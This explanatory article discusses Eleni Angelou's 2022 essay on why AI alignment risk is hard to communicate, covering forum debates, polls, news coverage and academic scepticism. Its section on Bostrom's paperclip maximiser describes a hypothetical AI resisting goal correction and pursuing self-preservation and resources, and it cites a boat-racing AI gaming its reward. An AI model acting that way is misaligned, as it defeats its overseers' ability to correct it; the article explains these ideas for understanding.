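# Eleni Angelou's "Alignment is hard. Communicating that, might be harder"

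## What does the post say, and what prompted it?

*Alignment is hard. Communicating that, might be harder* (2022) is an essay of about a thousand words by Eleni Angelou, then a doctoral student in philosophy at the City University of New York (CUNY). She posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites whose users had been discussing the dangers of artificial intelligence for years. She writes about what happens when those users try to discuss these dangers with anyone else. She asks why the news ignored a problem that they considered the most pressing in the world, and why academics who heard about it so often dismissed it.

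Angelou presents the essay as an attempt to make sense of her own experience and thanks McKenna Fitzgerald for a recent conversation on the topic. She reports no surveys or counts of media coverage. Both copies are dated 1 September 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most of the public she was describing had never talked to a capable chatbot.

### The vocabulary

Angelou writes for insiders and defines almost none of her terms. AI safety is work on preventing AI from causing serious harm. In her essay it mainly means work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

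AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Insiders worry about it most in connection with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. In November 2022 the presenters of *Poster session on AI safety* told a conference of some 380 people in New Orleans, most of them academics, that alignment is the problem of how to get AGI to do what we want, and that it seemed so far "surprisingly and worryingly difficult". Estimates of how soon AGI will arrive are called timelines, and a person with short timelines expects it soon.

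Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its members give money to prevent malaria and campaign against factory farming, and many work on existential risk. The rationalists are the community around LessWrong, who care about sound reasoning and began worrying about AI early. The New York Times, in a passage that a LessWrong user quoted in *EY in the New York Times* (2023), traced their origins to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who began warning in the early 2000s that AI could destroy humanity. The two groups overlap heavily, though many effective altruists care mainly about global poverty or animals. The newspaper treated them as one community, and Angelou also groups them together when she writes about the difficulty of talking to "non-EAs/Rationalists". These outsiders include both professors and ordinary viewers of the evening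 news.

### The author and the date

Angelou came to AI from the philosophy of science. According to her CV, she took a degree in history and philosophy of science in Athens in 2020, with a thesis on laws of nature, and started her doctorate at CUNY the same year. Her early conference talks were about scientific laws, intuitions in science and what Henry David Thoreau could offer environmentalists. The first talk about AI in the CV's selection was "Values in Artificial Agents: The Urgency of the Alignment Problem", given at a graduate conference at the London School of Economics on 28–29 October 2022, eight weeks after the essay. In 2023 she led a research project at AI Safety Camp and held a fellowship in a programme that studies intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems.

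So she wrote the essay while she was changing fields, with philosophers for colleagues and a growing interest in a problem that many philosophers found odd. According to her CV, she chaired a "Machine Wisdom Workshop" at the University of Pittsburgh in May 2022. Less than four months later, she complained in the essay about philosophers of AI who argue over how to define "wisdom". She does not mention the workshop and may not have had it in mind, but she presumably knew such discussions at first hand.

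The essay's date is less certain than it looks. An archive page of the EA Forum's posts for 1 September 2022, which opens with Nathan Young's *What we are for?* (2022), lists Angelou's post at 11:45 a.m. with 17 points and one comment. (Points are upvotes minus downvotes, with more weight for users of higher standing.) The LessWrong cross-post went up about five hours later and had 7 points when it was archived. Neither figure suggests a large readership, since the most popular post on that day's EA Forum list had 357 points.

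It is unclear when Angelou first published the essay, because an EA Forum comment from 7 August 2022 links to it more than three weeks before its official date. The commenter may have added the link later, or Angelou may have published the essay in early August and the forum gave it a new date when she reposted it. The surviving records fit either explanation. Either way, she wrote it well before ChatGPT was released.

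### The argument

Angelou starts from a list of the world's most pressing problems published by 80,000 Hours, a charity with roots in effective altruism that advises people on how to do good with their careers. In 2022, AI safety was first in the list's highest-priority section, but Angelou writes that the news never discusses it. She asks what keeps it off television panels, and points out that the reason can't be a distaste for gloomy subjects, because journalists readily cover wars, pandemics and wildfires.

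The charity had restated its case on 29 August, three days before the essay's official date, when its researcher Benjamin Hilton announced a long new profile of the problem in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022). Hilton guessed that AI had about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, while noting that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others well above 50%. He estimated that around 300 people worldwide worked directly on reducing it, though his 90% confidence interval ran from about 100 to about 1,500. Spending on reducing the worst risks was roughly $50 million in 2020, compared with billions spent on making AI more capable.

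These numbers matter for Angelou's contrast because the charity ranks problems by how large, solvable and neglected they are, so a problem ranks higher partly because few people work on it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that its top problems will therefore tend to look unusual, and that it would have to move them down if working on them became common sense. It is not very surprising, then, that a topic could rank first with 80,000 Hours and get no attention from news editors. But neglect cannot explain the whole ranking. Hilton also judged AI a bigger threat to humanity's long-term flourishing than any other issue the charity knew of, and one would expect reporters to look into a threat of that size, if only to debunk it.

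The charity also judges neglect more by the people and money devoted to a problem than by headlines. In *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a more recent guide, 80,000 Hours concedes that AI can seem to be all anyone talks about, but estimates that only around 1,000 people work on alignment and control. AI has topped the charity's list since 2016, according to its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), though the charity has widened what it means by the problem. The older profile dealt mainly with AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. In June 2025 the charity added, near the top of the list, the danger that a small group of people could use AI to seize power.

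The word "never" in Angelou's complaint is too strong. The philosopher Huw Price had written about AI and existential risk in the New York Times in 2013, and a LessWrong user shared the piece in *[LINK] NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*. On 6 September 2022, five days after Angelou published her essay, an EA Forum post titled "A New York Times article on AI risk" linked to it. Her complaint makes more sense as a claim about regular coverage, like that of climate change.

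As Angelou understands it, effective altruists mostly preferred to stay silent about alignment because they feared that blunt public warnings would cause panic. She finds this reasonable, and even says that it makes sense not to want alignment in the news. But some of the people who never hear about the problem could have helped to solve it, and one purpose of science communication is to attract thinkers to a problem. Angelou credits the EA community with understanding this and planning accordingly. Her position is awkward because she does not explain how the community can reach everyone who could help without also alerting the wider public.

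Her next group is scholars outside the two communities who hear the argument but resist it, often because it sounds like science fiction. She then turns to AI ethics, which in 2022 centred largely on harms already under way. Her example is image software that fails to reflect the racial and gender diversity of actual people. She calls such bias a serious technical and social problem, but worries that an outsider who reads only this work might conclude that misalignment is just biased algorithms. She wants the field to say plainly that existential risks deserve more effort than other risks.

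The essay closes with a list of eight reasons why AI safety is difficult to talk about, from the strangeness of the subject to unsettled questions in the philosophy of science. Angelou offers no remedy for any of them. She wants capable people to hear about alignment and AI ethicists to rearrange their priorities, but the essay doesn't explain how to achieve either, or what to say to a sceptical colleague over lunch.

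### The same question on the EA Forum

Other people on the forum were also considering how to explain AI risk to outsiders that summer. On 5 August 2022 a user announced $20,000 in bounties for public materials about AI safety. The next day Angelou asked the forum for the most convincing argument about AI risks and received two comments. On 9 August Marcel D posted *How/When Should One Introduce AI Risk Arguments to People Unfamiliar With the Idea?* (2022).

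The largest of these discussions began on 7 August, when Olivia Addy asked *Why does no one care about AI?* (2022). It drew 47 comments and contains the puzzling early link to Angelou's essay. Addy was learning about AI and felt that she ought to be terrified, yet her fears seemed overblown whenever she talked to people outside EA. She wrote that strangers understand a worry about pandemics or nuclear war, but anyone who brings up unaligned AI comes across as having watched too many films. She had also spent about five minutes looking through mainstream news sites, where she found a little on discrimination by algorithms and a lot of cheerful material, including a story about rangers who use AI to help protect India's tigers. Addy admitted that this was not a proper analysis, but she did more checking than Angelou reports doing.

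One commenter attributed the indifference to a lack of precedents. Covid-19 and Ebola help people picture a worse pandemic, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki help them picture nuclear war, but the commenter could not think of a small-scale version of an AI that escapes control. The commenter suggested drawing attention to harms that AI was already causing, such as surveillance and discrimination, to make the larger danger feel more real, and proposed a study to test the idea. In her essay, Angelou feared the opposite, that talk of biased algorithms would hide the existential problem, and neither she nor the commenter had evidence.

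Another reply imagined how a news editor might think. Climate campaigners could at least tell the public to cut carbon emissions, but people worried about AI had no comparable demand to make, and an audience that can do nothing about a danger may as well forget it. Several others had noticed something similar when talking to friends, who tended to agree that very advanced AI could be very dangerous and then left the matter to the experts.

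Some commenters rejected Addy's premise. One cited a survey of researchers from leading AI conferences in 2015, in which the median respondent gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as human extinction. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, and a sceptic in the thread objected that the answer meant little if it came from people who thought such machines almost impossible. Someone replied that the median respondent gave such machines a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. Another commenter disputed the other half of the premise, that effective altruists agree about AI, by pointing out that global poverty was still the top priority in a 2020 survey of the movement.

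One commenter linked to a poll of the general public in which 67% of respondents were concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable. Another cited a Swiss survey about the fear that an artificial superintelligence would emerge and robots would take power over humans. Among 1,245 members of the public, 11% feared this very much and 37% a bit, compared with 2% and 23% among 327 opinion leaders from fields such as business and science. The sample sizes match those of a poll by the research firm M.I.S Trend and the newspaper Le Temps, which Swissinfo covered in *Most Swiss distrust Big Tech when it comes to artificial intelligence*.

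The commenter who found the Swiss figures called them very weak evidence against Addy and gave a reason from the same survey, which also asked people to pick their three greatest concerns about AI from five options, one of which was "others". Only 41% included AI that surpasses human intelligence, compared with the 60% expected if people had picked at random, and 12% put it first. This fits Addy's suspicion that people may say they are worried when a pollster asks but otherwise hardly think about it. If she was right, "no one cares" was an exaggeration, but Angelou's narrower complaint, that the subject never made it onto a television panel, could be true even if the polls were accurate.

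## Would blunt warnings about AI cause panic?

In *Alignment is hard. Communicating that, might be harder*, Angelou describes a rough "EA consensus" that blunt public warnings would cause "social havoc". She gives two reasons to take this fear seriously.

One risk is that people would misunderstand the warning. Angelou thinks the average person pictures the danger either as a new Industrial Revolution, in which machines take jobs, or as a science-fiction film, in which robots wage war and burn cities. She imagines telling such a person that humanity may be close to a turning point in its history because of AI, as Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in his blog series *The Most Important Century*. Someone worried about jobs might join a movement of modern Luddites, while someone picturing a robot war might anxiously prepare to fight.

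Angelou also expects chaos if people understand the warning perfectly. Investors who believe in short timelines might cause the stock market to collapse, and others might break laws and moral codes because they think nothing matters if the end is near. If she is right, explaining the warning better would not prevent the chaos, because the message itself would cause it.

This is the bolder claim, and Angelou offers no evidence for it. The users of the two forums where she posted had already absorbed the message by 2022. Earlier that year, Yudkowsky had published a LessWrong post about dying with dignity that treated humanity's survival as very unlikely. His readers argued about it at length, but there was no crime wave among them. They are an unusual group, so this is weak evidence about how a whole country would react, but it counts against the idea that understanding alone makes people lawless.

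Angelou weighs this fear against the need for recruits, who can't help with a problem they never hear about. She admits that finding them is challenging and sometimes risky.

### Objections from readers

One LessWrong reader was confused by the talk of a consensus. Yudkowsky had been blunt in public ever since he began to worry about AI, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had received a lot of media attention for his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The reader knew of no agreement among effective altruists that any of this had been a mistake. The reader's simpler explanation for the lack of coverage was that news has to be new. A philosopher who warns that superintelligence could destroy humanity, with endorsements from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, makes a good story once. After that, reporters need a development that an ordinary person would notice.

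AI safety researchers did tend to be discreet, but they seem to have had a motive other than preventing panic. According to *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, the field avoided attention because attention might start a race to build superintelligence. Bostrom's book did help inspire the founding of OpenAI. People with this worry are afraid of ambitious engineers and investors, so they would have reason to keep quiet even if they expected the public to stay calm.

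A user called DialecticEel found the havoc argument "odd and patronising". Climate change was not an obvious threat at first, yet most of the public now understands it reasonably well, which has led to a lot of change. DialecticEel also suggested a less flattering motive for silence, which is that people working on AI safety look proactive as long as the public knows nothing, whereas an informed public would see how unprepared they are. Besides, LessWrong is a public website, so its users could hardly control where their ideas went.

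Someone replied that climate change was exactly what worried people, because it had become a partisan issue and about half of American politicians now more or less had to oppose action on it since the other side supported it. DialecticEel called this a great point but added that technology companies were already putting profit ahead of civil discourse, and that talking only about superintelligence was too lenient on them.

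Another reader thought that people dismissed the danger as something out of the Terminator films. This reader suggested that several respected figures say publicly that it sounds crazy but is the biggest threat of our time, and wanted to be able to appeal to their authority when explaining the problem to friends.

A commenter on the EA Forum accepted that publicity might cause havoc but asked whether that would be so bad. The commenter argued that a campaign might lead to regulations that "choke the life out of AI capabilities progress", as they believed the FDA had done to biomedical innovation.

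The last objection was to focusing on AI, which one LessWrong user called a symptom of humanity's failure to manage a "knowledge explosion". The user compared AI, nuclear weapons and genetic engineering to products from an ever-faster assembly line, and said effective altruists inspect each product but ignore the line. Another user replied that most people worried about existential risk would agree, and that "AI safety" was partly shorthand for the larger problem. The first user had spent a couple of weeks on the EA Forum without finding any of their articles about it, and asked where they were. The exchange has little bearing on panic, since a warning about all of technology could frighten people just as much.

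### How the warnings reached the news

The wish for respected figures came true within nine months. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

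Coverage had already picked up that spring. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, and a journalist asked about the danger at a White House press briefing. Later the US Senate held a bipartisan forum with the words "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" in its title, according to *The Problem*. This fits the reader's theory about novelty, because ChatGPT and its successors had given reporters something new that anyone could see.

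Angelou seems to have welcomed the change. In March 2023, six months after writing that it made sense to keep alignment out of the news, she shared a New York Times column by Ezra Klein under her EA Forum username, Eleni_A. Klein stressed that nobody understands how these systems work. A friend from outside AI safety had sent her the column, calling it the scariest article they had read and worrying that they hadn't been taking the subject seriously. Angelou thought it might describe the risk in language that helps people think about it.

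By 2026 warnings were coming from inside the AI companies, so the silence that Angelou described had ended, whatever the reason for it. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September several of the industry's leaders called for a slowdown.

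### What the public thinks

Many Americans were worried about AI before most of these warnings appeared. The Monmouth University Poll (2023) asked 805 adults in late January 2023 whether they worried that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Fifty-five percent were very or somewhat worried, up from 44% in 2015, and the share who were very worried had risen from 16% to 25%. Preceding questions about subjects such as armed drones may have made people gloomier, though the pollsters had asked most of those in 2015 too.

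Hearing more about AI does not seem to explain the worry. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about recent developments rose from 12% to 35% between the two polls, but in 2023 people who followed the news closely were about as worried as people who didn't. This is some evidence against the idea that coverage spreads alarm, although the poll came too early to measure the effect of the 2023 statement.

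Other polls from 2023 gave similar results. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey reported by Business Insider, 61% of American adults saw AI as a threat to humanity. In YouGov polling, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, but at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people.

These polls also bear on the fear that AI would become a partisan issue like climate change, and the 2023 results were mixed. In the Reuters and Ipsos survey, 70% of Donald Trump's voters saw AI as a danger to civilisation, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. But in Monmouth's poll, 70% of Democrats favoured a federal agency to regulate AI, compared with only 36% of Republicans. Voters in both parties could therefore see AI as dangerous and still disagree about what to do.

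More recently, a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll found that existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, according to Transformer. A 2026 NBC News poll found that voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Neither result shows whether the share of people worried about extinction has grown since Monmouth's poll, but together they suggest that people can strongly dislike AI without thinking much about extinction.

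### Did the havoc come?

The closest thing to a test of Angelou's market prediction came on 14 September 2026, the Monday after AI executives called for a slowdown. Technology shares fell around the world, but the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, lost only 0.6% that day, CBS News reported in *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). The chipmakers Nvidia and Micron fell further, by 3.4% and 5.3%. Investors were worried about whether spending on AI would last, rather than deciding that money was pointless because the end was near. On 6 October, the Nasdaq set a new record.

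A much larger fall followed in November, when the Nasdaq 100 was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in a day. Reuters, in a report carried by The Korea Times as *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), blamed doubts about financing and the returns on AI spending. Investors also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would delay data centre construction. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, noted that the crash came two days after voters overwhelmingly rejected data centres. Neither account attributes the crash to fear of extinction.

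The commenter who hoped that havoc would slow AI down may therefore have been partly right, though the anger that slows it may be about data centres, which people can oppose without having any view about superintelligence. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the new data-centre capacity that the United States was expected to add in 2028. An investment manager quoted by Reuters expected people to object to nearby data centres that strain the power grid and water systems.

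The violence is harder to dismiss. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, alleges that a 20-year-old man travelled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company. According to the complaint, on 10 April 2026 he threw a Molotov cocktail at the executive's home, then tried to break into the company's headquarters and told people there that he meant to burn it down and kill anyone inside. The target was Sam Altman of OpenAI, and nobody was hurt. Police found a document on the man that called for killing AI executives and listed names and addresses. Fortune reported in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) that the document also discussed "our impending extinction".

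Much about the case is still disputed. The man has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and accused prosecutors of oversimplifying the facts, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were looking in June for a woman they thought might have helped him. Within 48 hours of the attack, police also arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to the first suspect, and their motive is unclear.

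If the prosecutors are right, fear of extinction contributed to at least one serious crime. But the crime doesn't fit the reasoning in Angelou's essay, where people break the law because nothing matters any more. The author of the document seems to have thought that a great deal mattered and that violence could still prevent the disaster. He asked others to join him. Someone who turns to violence to prevent a disaster calls for a different response from someone in despair, and might listen to an argument that violence won't work.

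Many people on social media cheered the attack. Transformer compared their jokes to the adulation of Luigi Mangione, whom many young people treated as a folk hero after the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024. The cheering looks more like hostility to rich and powerful executives than fear of superintelligence. PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt the development of more powerful AI, condemned the attack unequivocally. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on the group's public chat server.

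Peaceful protests about extinction have stayed small. In March 2026, a march against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people in San Francisco, one of the most promising cities for such an event. AI-generated coverage showed a dense crowd and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS", although the signs that Transformer described were about smarter AI and a pause. The generated banner matches the mistake Angelou had predicted the public would make, which was to take warnings about alignment for complaints about jobs.

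This evidence is a limited test of her argument. She asked what would happen if the public took short timelines seriously, and most people may still not do so, even if they tell pollsters they are worried. But since 2023, prominent experts have repeatedly warned of extinction in very visible places without causing general disorder.

### The case for plain speaking

Some people who once preferred to work behind the scenes now think their caution was a mistake. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) urges people to say what they actually believe about the danger, "loudly and often". Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, and the two were about to publish the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

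Soares argues that listeners will treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as a serious and widely shared concern. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official expressed more worry about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting in as little as three years.

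Soares's main evidence is how people received the book before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares admits that few of the celebrities they emailed out of the blue answered, and that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Overall, these responses suggest that some serious people will listen to a blunt warning without ridiculing it. They are weaker evidence about the general public, who were not asked for endorsements.

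Soares also describes how he and a friend drew opposite lessons from the California governor's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The friend, who had helped draft the bill, thought a slightly weaker version might have survived. Soares thought it should have been much more explicit about extinction, because politicians had mistaken it for an ordinary attempt to regulate a young industry. He concedes that the veto supports neither view. The friend later found the book's endorsements surprising, but cautioned that what works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

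Commenters mostly objected to the manner Soares recommends. One argued that people should state their concerns plainly but never act as if those concerns are obvious to someone who has not thought about them, because that person will feel unable to disagree. Another warned that people have learned to ignore anyone who says a tiny chance of catastrophe deserves their attention. Soares agreed that appealing to a tiny chance is a bad argument and blamed its use on a lack of courage, since most people who make it think the chance is substantial.

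The best arguments for caution today have little to do with panic. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that he was wary of pitching existential risk to the "lowest common denominator". He worries that a popular movement would take up causes such as child safety and data centres and drop existential risk. It could also damage what he considers the field's best assets, its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the people who organise will shape the result. The public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, so Leicht is probably right that a mass movement would focus on something else. But for the same reason, efforts to reduce existential risk seem unlikely to win much support without allies.

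Warnings can also damage credibility if they come too early. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini recalls a 2019 dinner where OpenAI gathered researchers to discuss the implications of its language model GPT-2. He went as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI was being unreasonably cautious, and he still thinks he was basically right about that model. An EA Forum user similarly worried that the alarm in 2023 might look a bit silly if no catastrophe had happened by 2028. This risk is a good reason to be honest about uncertain timelines, but hardly a reason to hide the concern altogether.

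Publicity about AI risk has attracted helpers, but nobody can choose who they are. John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's article in TIME. He now runs a nonprofit that explains existential risk to ordinary people. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement, but they parted ways a little over two weeks later. Clips had emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

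Angelou has chosen a quieter way to bring people into AI safety than blunt warnings. Since May 2026 she has been a research manager at MATS, a programme that trains new researchers in the field.

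## Why do academics resist the argument?

Angelou also worries about scholars who hear the case for AI risk and dismiss it. In *Alignment is hard. Communicating that, might be harder*, she imagines discussing alignment with someone who finds Nick Bostrom's paperclips argument "too weird to be good analytic philosophy" and decides it must be science fiction. She thinks people may react like this for many background reasons, and that this reaction won't help if AGI arrives soon. She doesn't explain Bostrom's argument because she is writing for insiders.

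### The paperclip maximiser

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) asked what might motivate a superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He warned against assuming that it would have human motives. It might be content to serve humanity, with no desire to revolt, or its only goal might be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

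In Bostrom's story, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in a machine's goal system. The machine pursues the mistaken goal, and because it is far better than people at science and planning, it succeeds in turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The programmers can't correct the goal because the machine would resist. Bostrom reasons that an agent judges its options by its current goals, and a machine that stopped valuing paperclips would make fewer of them.

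Paperclips were chosen deliberately. According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), they suit the example because nobody is likely to build a paperclip-maximizing machine and because the goal stirs little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning a war.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) set out two general claims behind the story. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence, whether low or high, puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. A machine built to cure cancer would need electricity and laboratories too, so the argument doesn't depend on anyone choosing a silly goal.

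### Fair objections and refusals

Weirdness is a poor reason for a philosopher to reject an example. Analytic philosophers have discussed runaway trolleys for decades, and in a famous paper on abortion Judith Jarvis Thomson asked readers to imagine that music lovers had kidnapped them and connected them to an unconscious violinist. Such cases can test a principle even if nobody expects them to happen. The paperclip maximiser tests the principle that any very intelligent machine would have decent goals.

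But Bostrom also wanted people to worry about the real future, and describing something possible isn't enough for that. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, lists what else must be true. It must be possible to build machines vastly better than people at the skills needed to take over the world, and engineers must be able to do so fairly soon. The machines must also be liable, unless their designers take great care, to develop goals that conflict with human welfare. An objection is fair if it gives a reason to doubt one of these claims, or to doubt that disaster follows from them.

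Häggström discusses one such objection, which the philosophers Müller and Cannon published in 2021. They argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI should be able to work out that killing humans to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that they confuse facts with values, because the machine need not share the values that make the killing wrong to us. Bostrom had already accepted that a superintelligence might surpass people at moral reasoning, but insisted that its designers would have to supply its motives. Häggström's reply will not satisfy philosophers who think that anyone who truly understands a moral fact must be moved by it. They have a serious disagreement with Bostrom on a subject they know well.

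Visitors to the New Orleans poster session on alignment also asked good questions. One was whether humans are just as dangerous as AGI, since they share the traits that supposedly make it dangerous. Another was whether developers could raise an AGI like a child, shaping its values through praise and blame while it is weak and then making it more capable in small steps. A third was why more computing power should lead to human-like intelligence.

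The presenters' problem was that few people came to their poster. One of them estimated that of some 380 people at the conference, about 60 knew of the topic, 25 glanced at the poster and 8 read it or talked to the presenters. Tiredness may explain some of this, since the session came at the end of a day of talks. The same presenter also suspected that philosophers rely heavily on the opinions of people they respect, and left Yudkowsky's name off the poster despite borrowing from him. One visitor had never heard of Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, but already agreed with the poster because the philosopher Peter Railton supposedly did.

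Dismissing the argument as science fiction without giving reasons is a refusal to engage with it. This is sometimes understandable, since nobody has time to investigate every prediction of catastrophe. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, admits to being sceptical of claims that nuclear power plants will drive civilisation to extinction. A scholar may reasonably decide to work on something else, but that doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

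The story's vividness can also mislead people who like it. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interviewee from the arts and humanities praised the "wonderful stories" in books about superintelligence, but pointed out that a risk isn't the greatest one just because it is easy to talk about. Carlini finds that because the extinction argument sounds like dystopian fiction, many reasonable researchers he talks to also dismiss dangers that he thinks are possibly just a few years away.

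### Conversations and surveys

Five weeks after Angelou's essay, Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, wrote about discussing AI safety with 100 to 200 academics, most of them PhD students. He found them more open than he expected. Postdoctoral researchers and professors were the most dismissive, although he had talked to only a handful of professors. People took him less seriously when he began with extinction than when he began with a technical problem that interested them, such as how little anyone understands about the way neural networks reach decisions.

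He also wrote down the case he usually made in *Marius' alignment pitch*, where he advises people to explain the argument without pressing anyone to agree, and to admit how much is uncertain. Hobbhahn prefers to talk about "uncontrollability" because "alignment" leads people to ask whose values the AI should have. One of his examples is a boat-racing game in which an AI learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. The example has the advantage of being real, and it illustrates part of Bostrom's point, that a machine can pursue the stated goal and miss the intended one.

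This is nearly the opposite of Soares's advice to state the danger loudly and often, though Soares was thinking of politicians and the public. One reader objected that academics will go on misunderstanding AI safety if nobody mentions extinction to them. Hobbhahn replied that many of his conversations did reach extinction, but only after about half an hour. His evidence is his own impressions, and some listeners may just have been polite. Even those who agreed with him rarely changed what they worked on, because they needed to publish and knew a move into AI safety could harm their careers.

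Surveys also suggest that many researchers consider the danger distant but not absurd. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews* summarises interviews with 97 AI researchers, 75% of whom said humanity would eventually build something like AGI. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years and 40% expected it in 50 to 200 years.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, mostly academics. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Many did not know the basic vocabulary. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it, and the same was true of 63% for instrumental convergence, the second of Bostrom's two claims.

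People who knew AI safety terms were less confident that humans would stay in control. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. But people who already worry about AI may read more about it, and the sample included about ten safety researchers who were bound to know the terms.

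An experiment within the survey gives Field's suggestion little support. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, read either a passage warning about the dangers of technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and rated the statements again. Their ratings barely changed. But a few minutes of reading may be too little to change an expert's mind. The response rate was also only about 10%, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

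Students at elite universities may be more sceptical than the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The surveys differ in date and setting, which may explain most of the gap.

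### A new field with few journal articles

Three of Angelou's eight reasons apply especially to academics. AI safety is a very new area of organised research, little of it appears in peer-reviewed journals, and philosophers still disagree about what makes a claim scientific.

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. But most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently, says David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion, though she now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science.

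The newness of alignment research is a weaker excuse for resisting the argument than it was in 2022. Applications to MATS, the training programme where Angelou works, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. But much of the growth has been in companies and non-profits, so a professor may still have no colleague in their department who works on alignment.

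The complaint about peer review was fair, though Bostrom's two theses had appeared in the journal Minds and Machines ten years before Angelou's essay. Angelou noticed that academics give little credit to blog posts, however rigorous. Hobbhahn noticed this too, but found that academics did take papers seriously, including preprints that hadn't been peer reviewed. The format seems to have been part of what put them off.

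A lack of peer review no longer sets AI safety apart from the rest of AI research as clearly as Angelou suggested, because preprints are now normal throughout machine learning. Researchers have largely abandoned journals because the field moves too fast. Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio, cites many preprints, and Field's survey is among its references.

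In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding academic venues. One was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. A sceptical professor could take that as strong evidence that the field is closed to outsiders.

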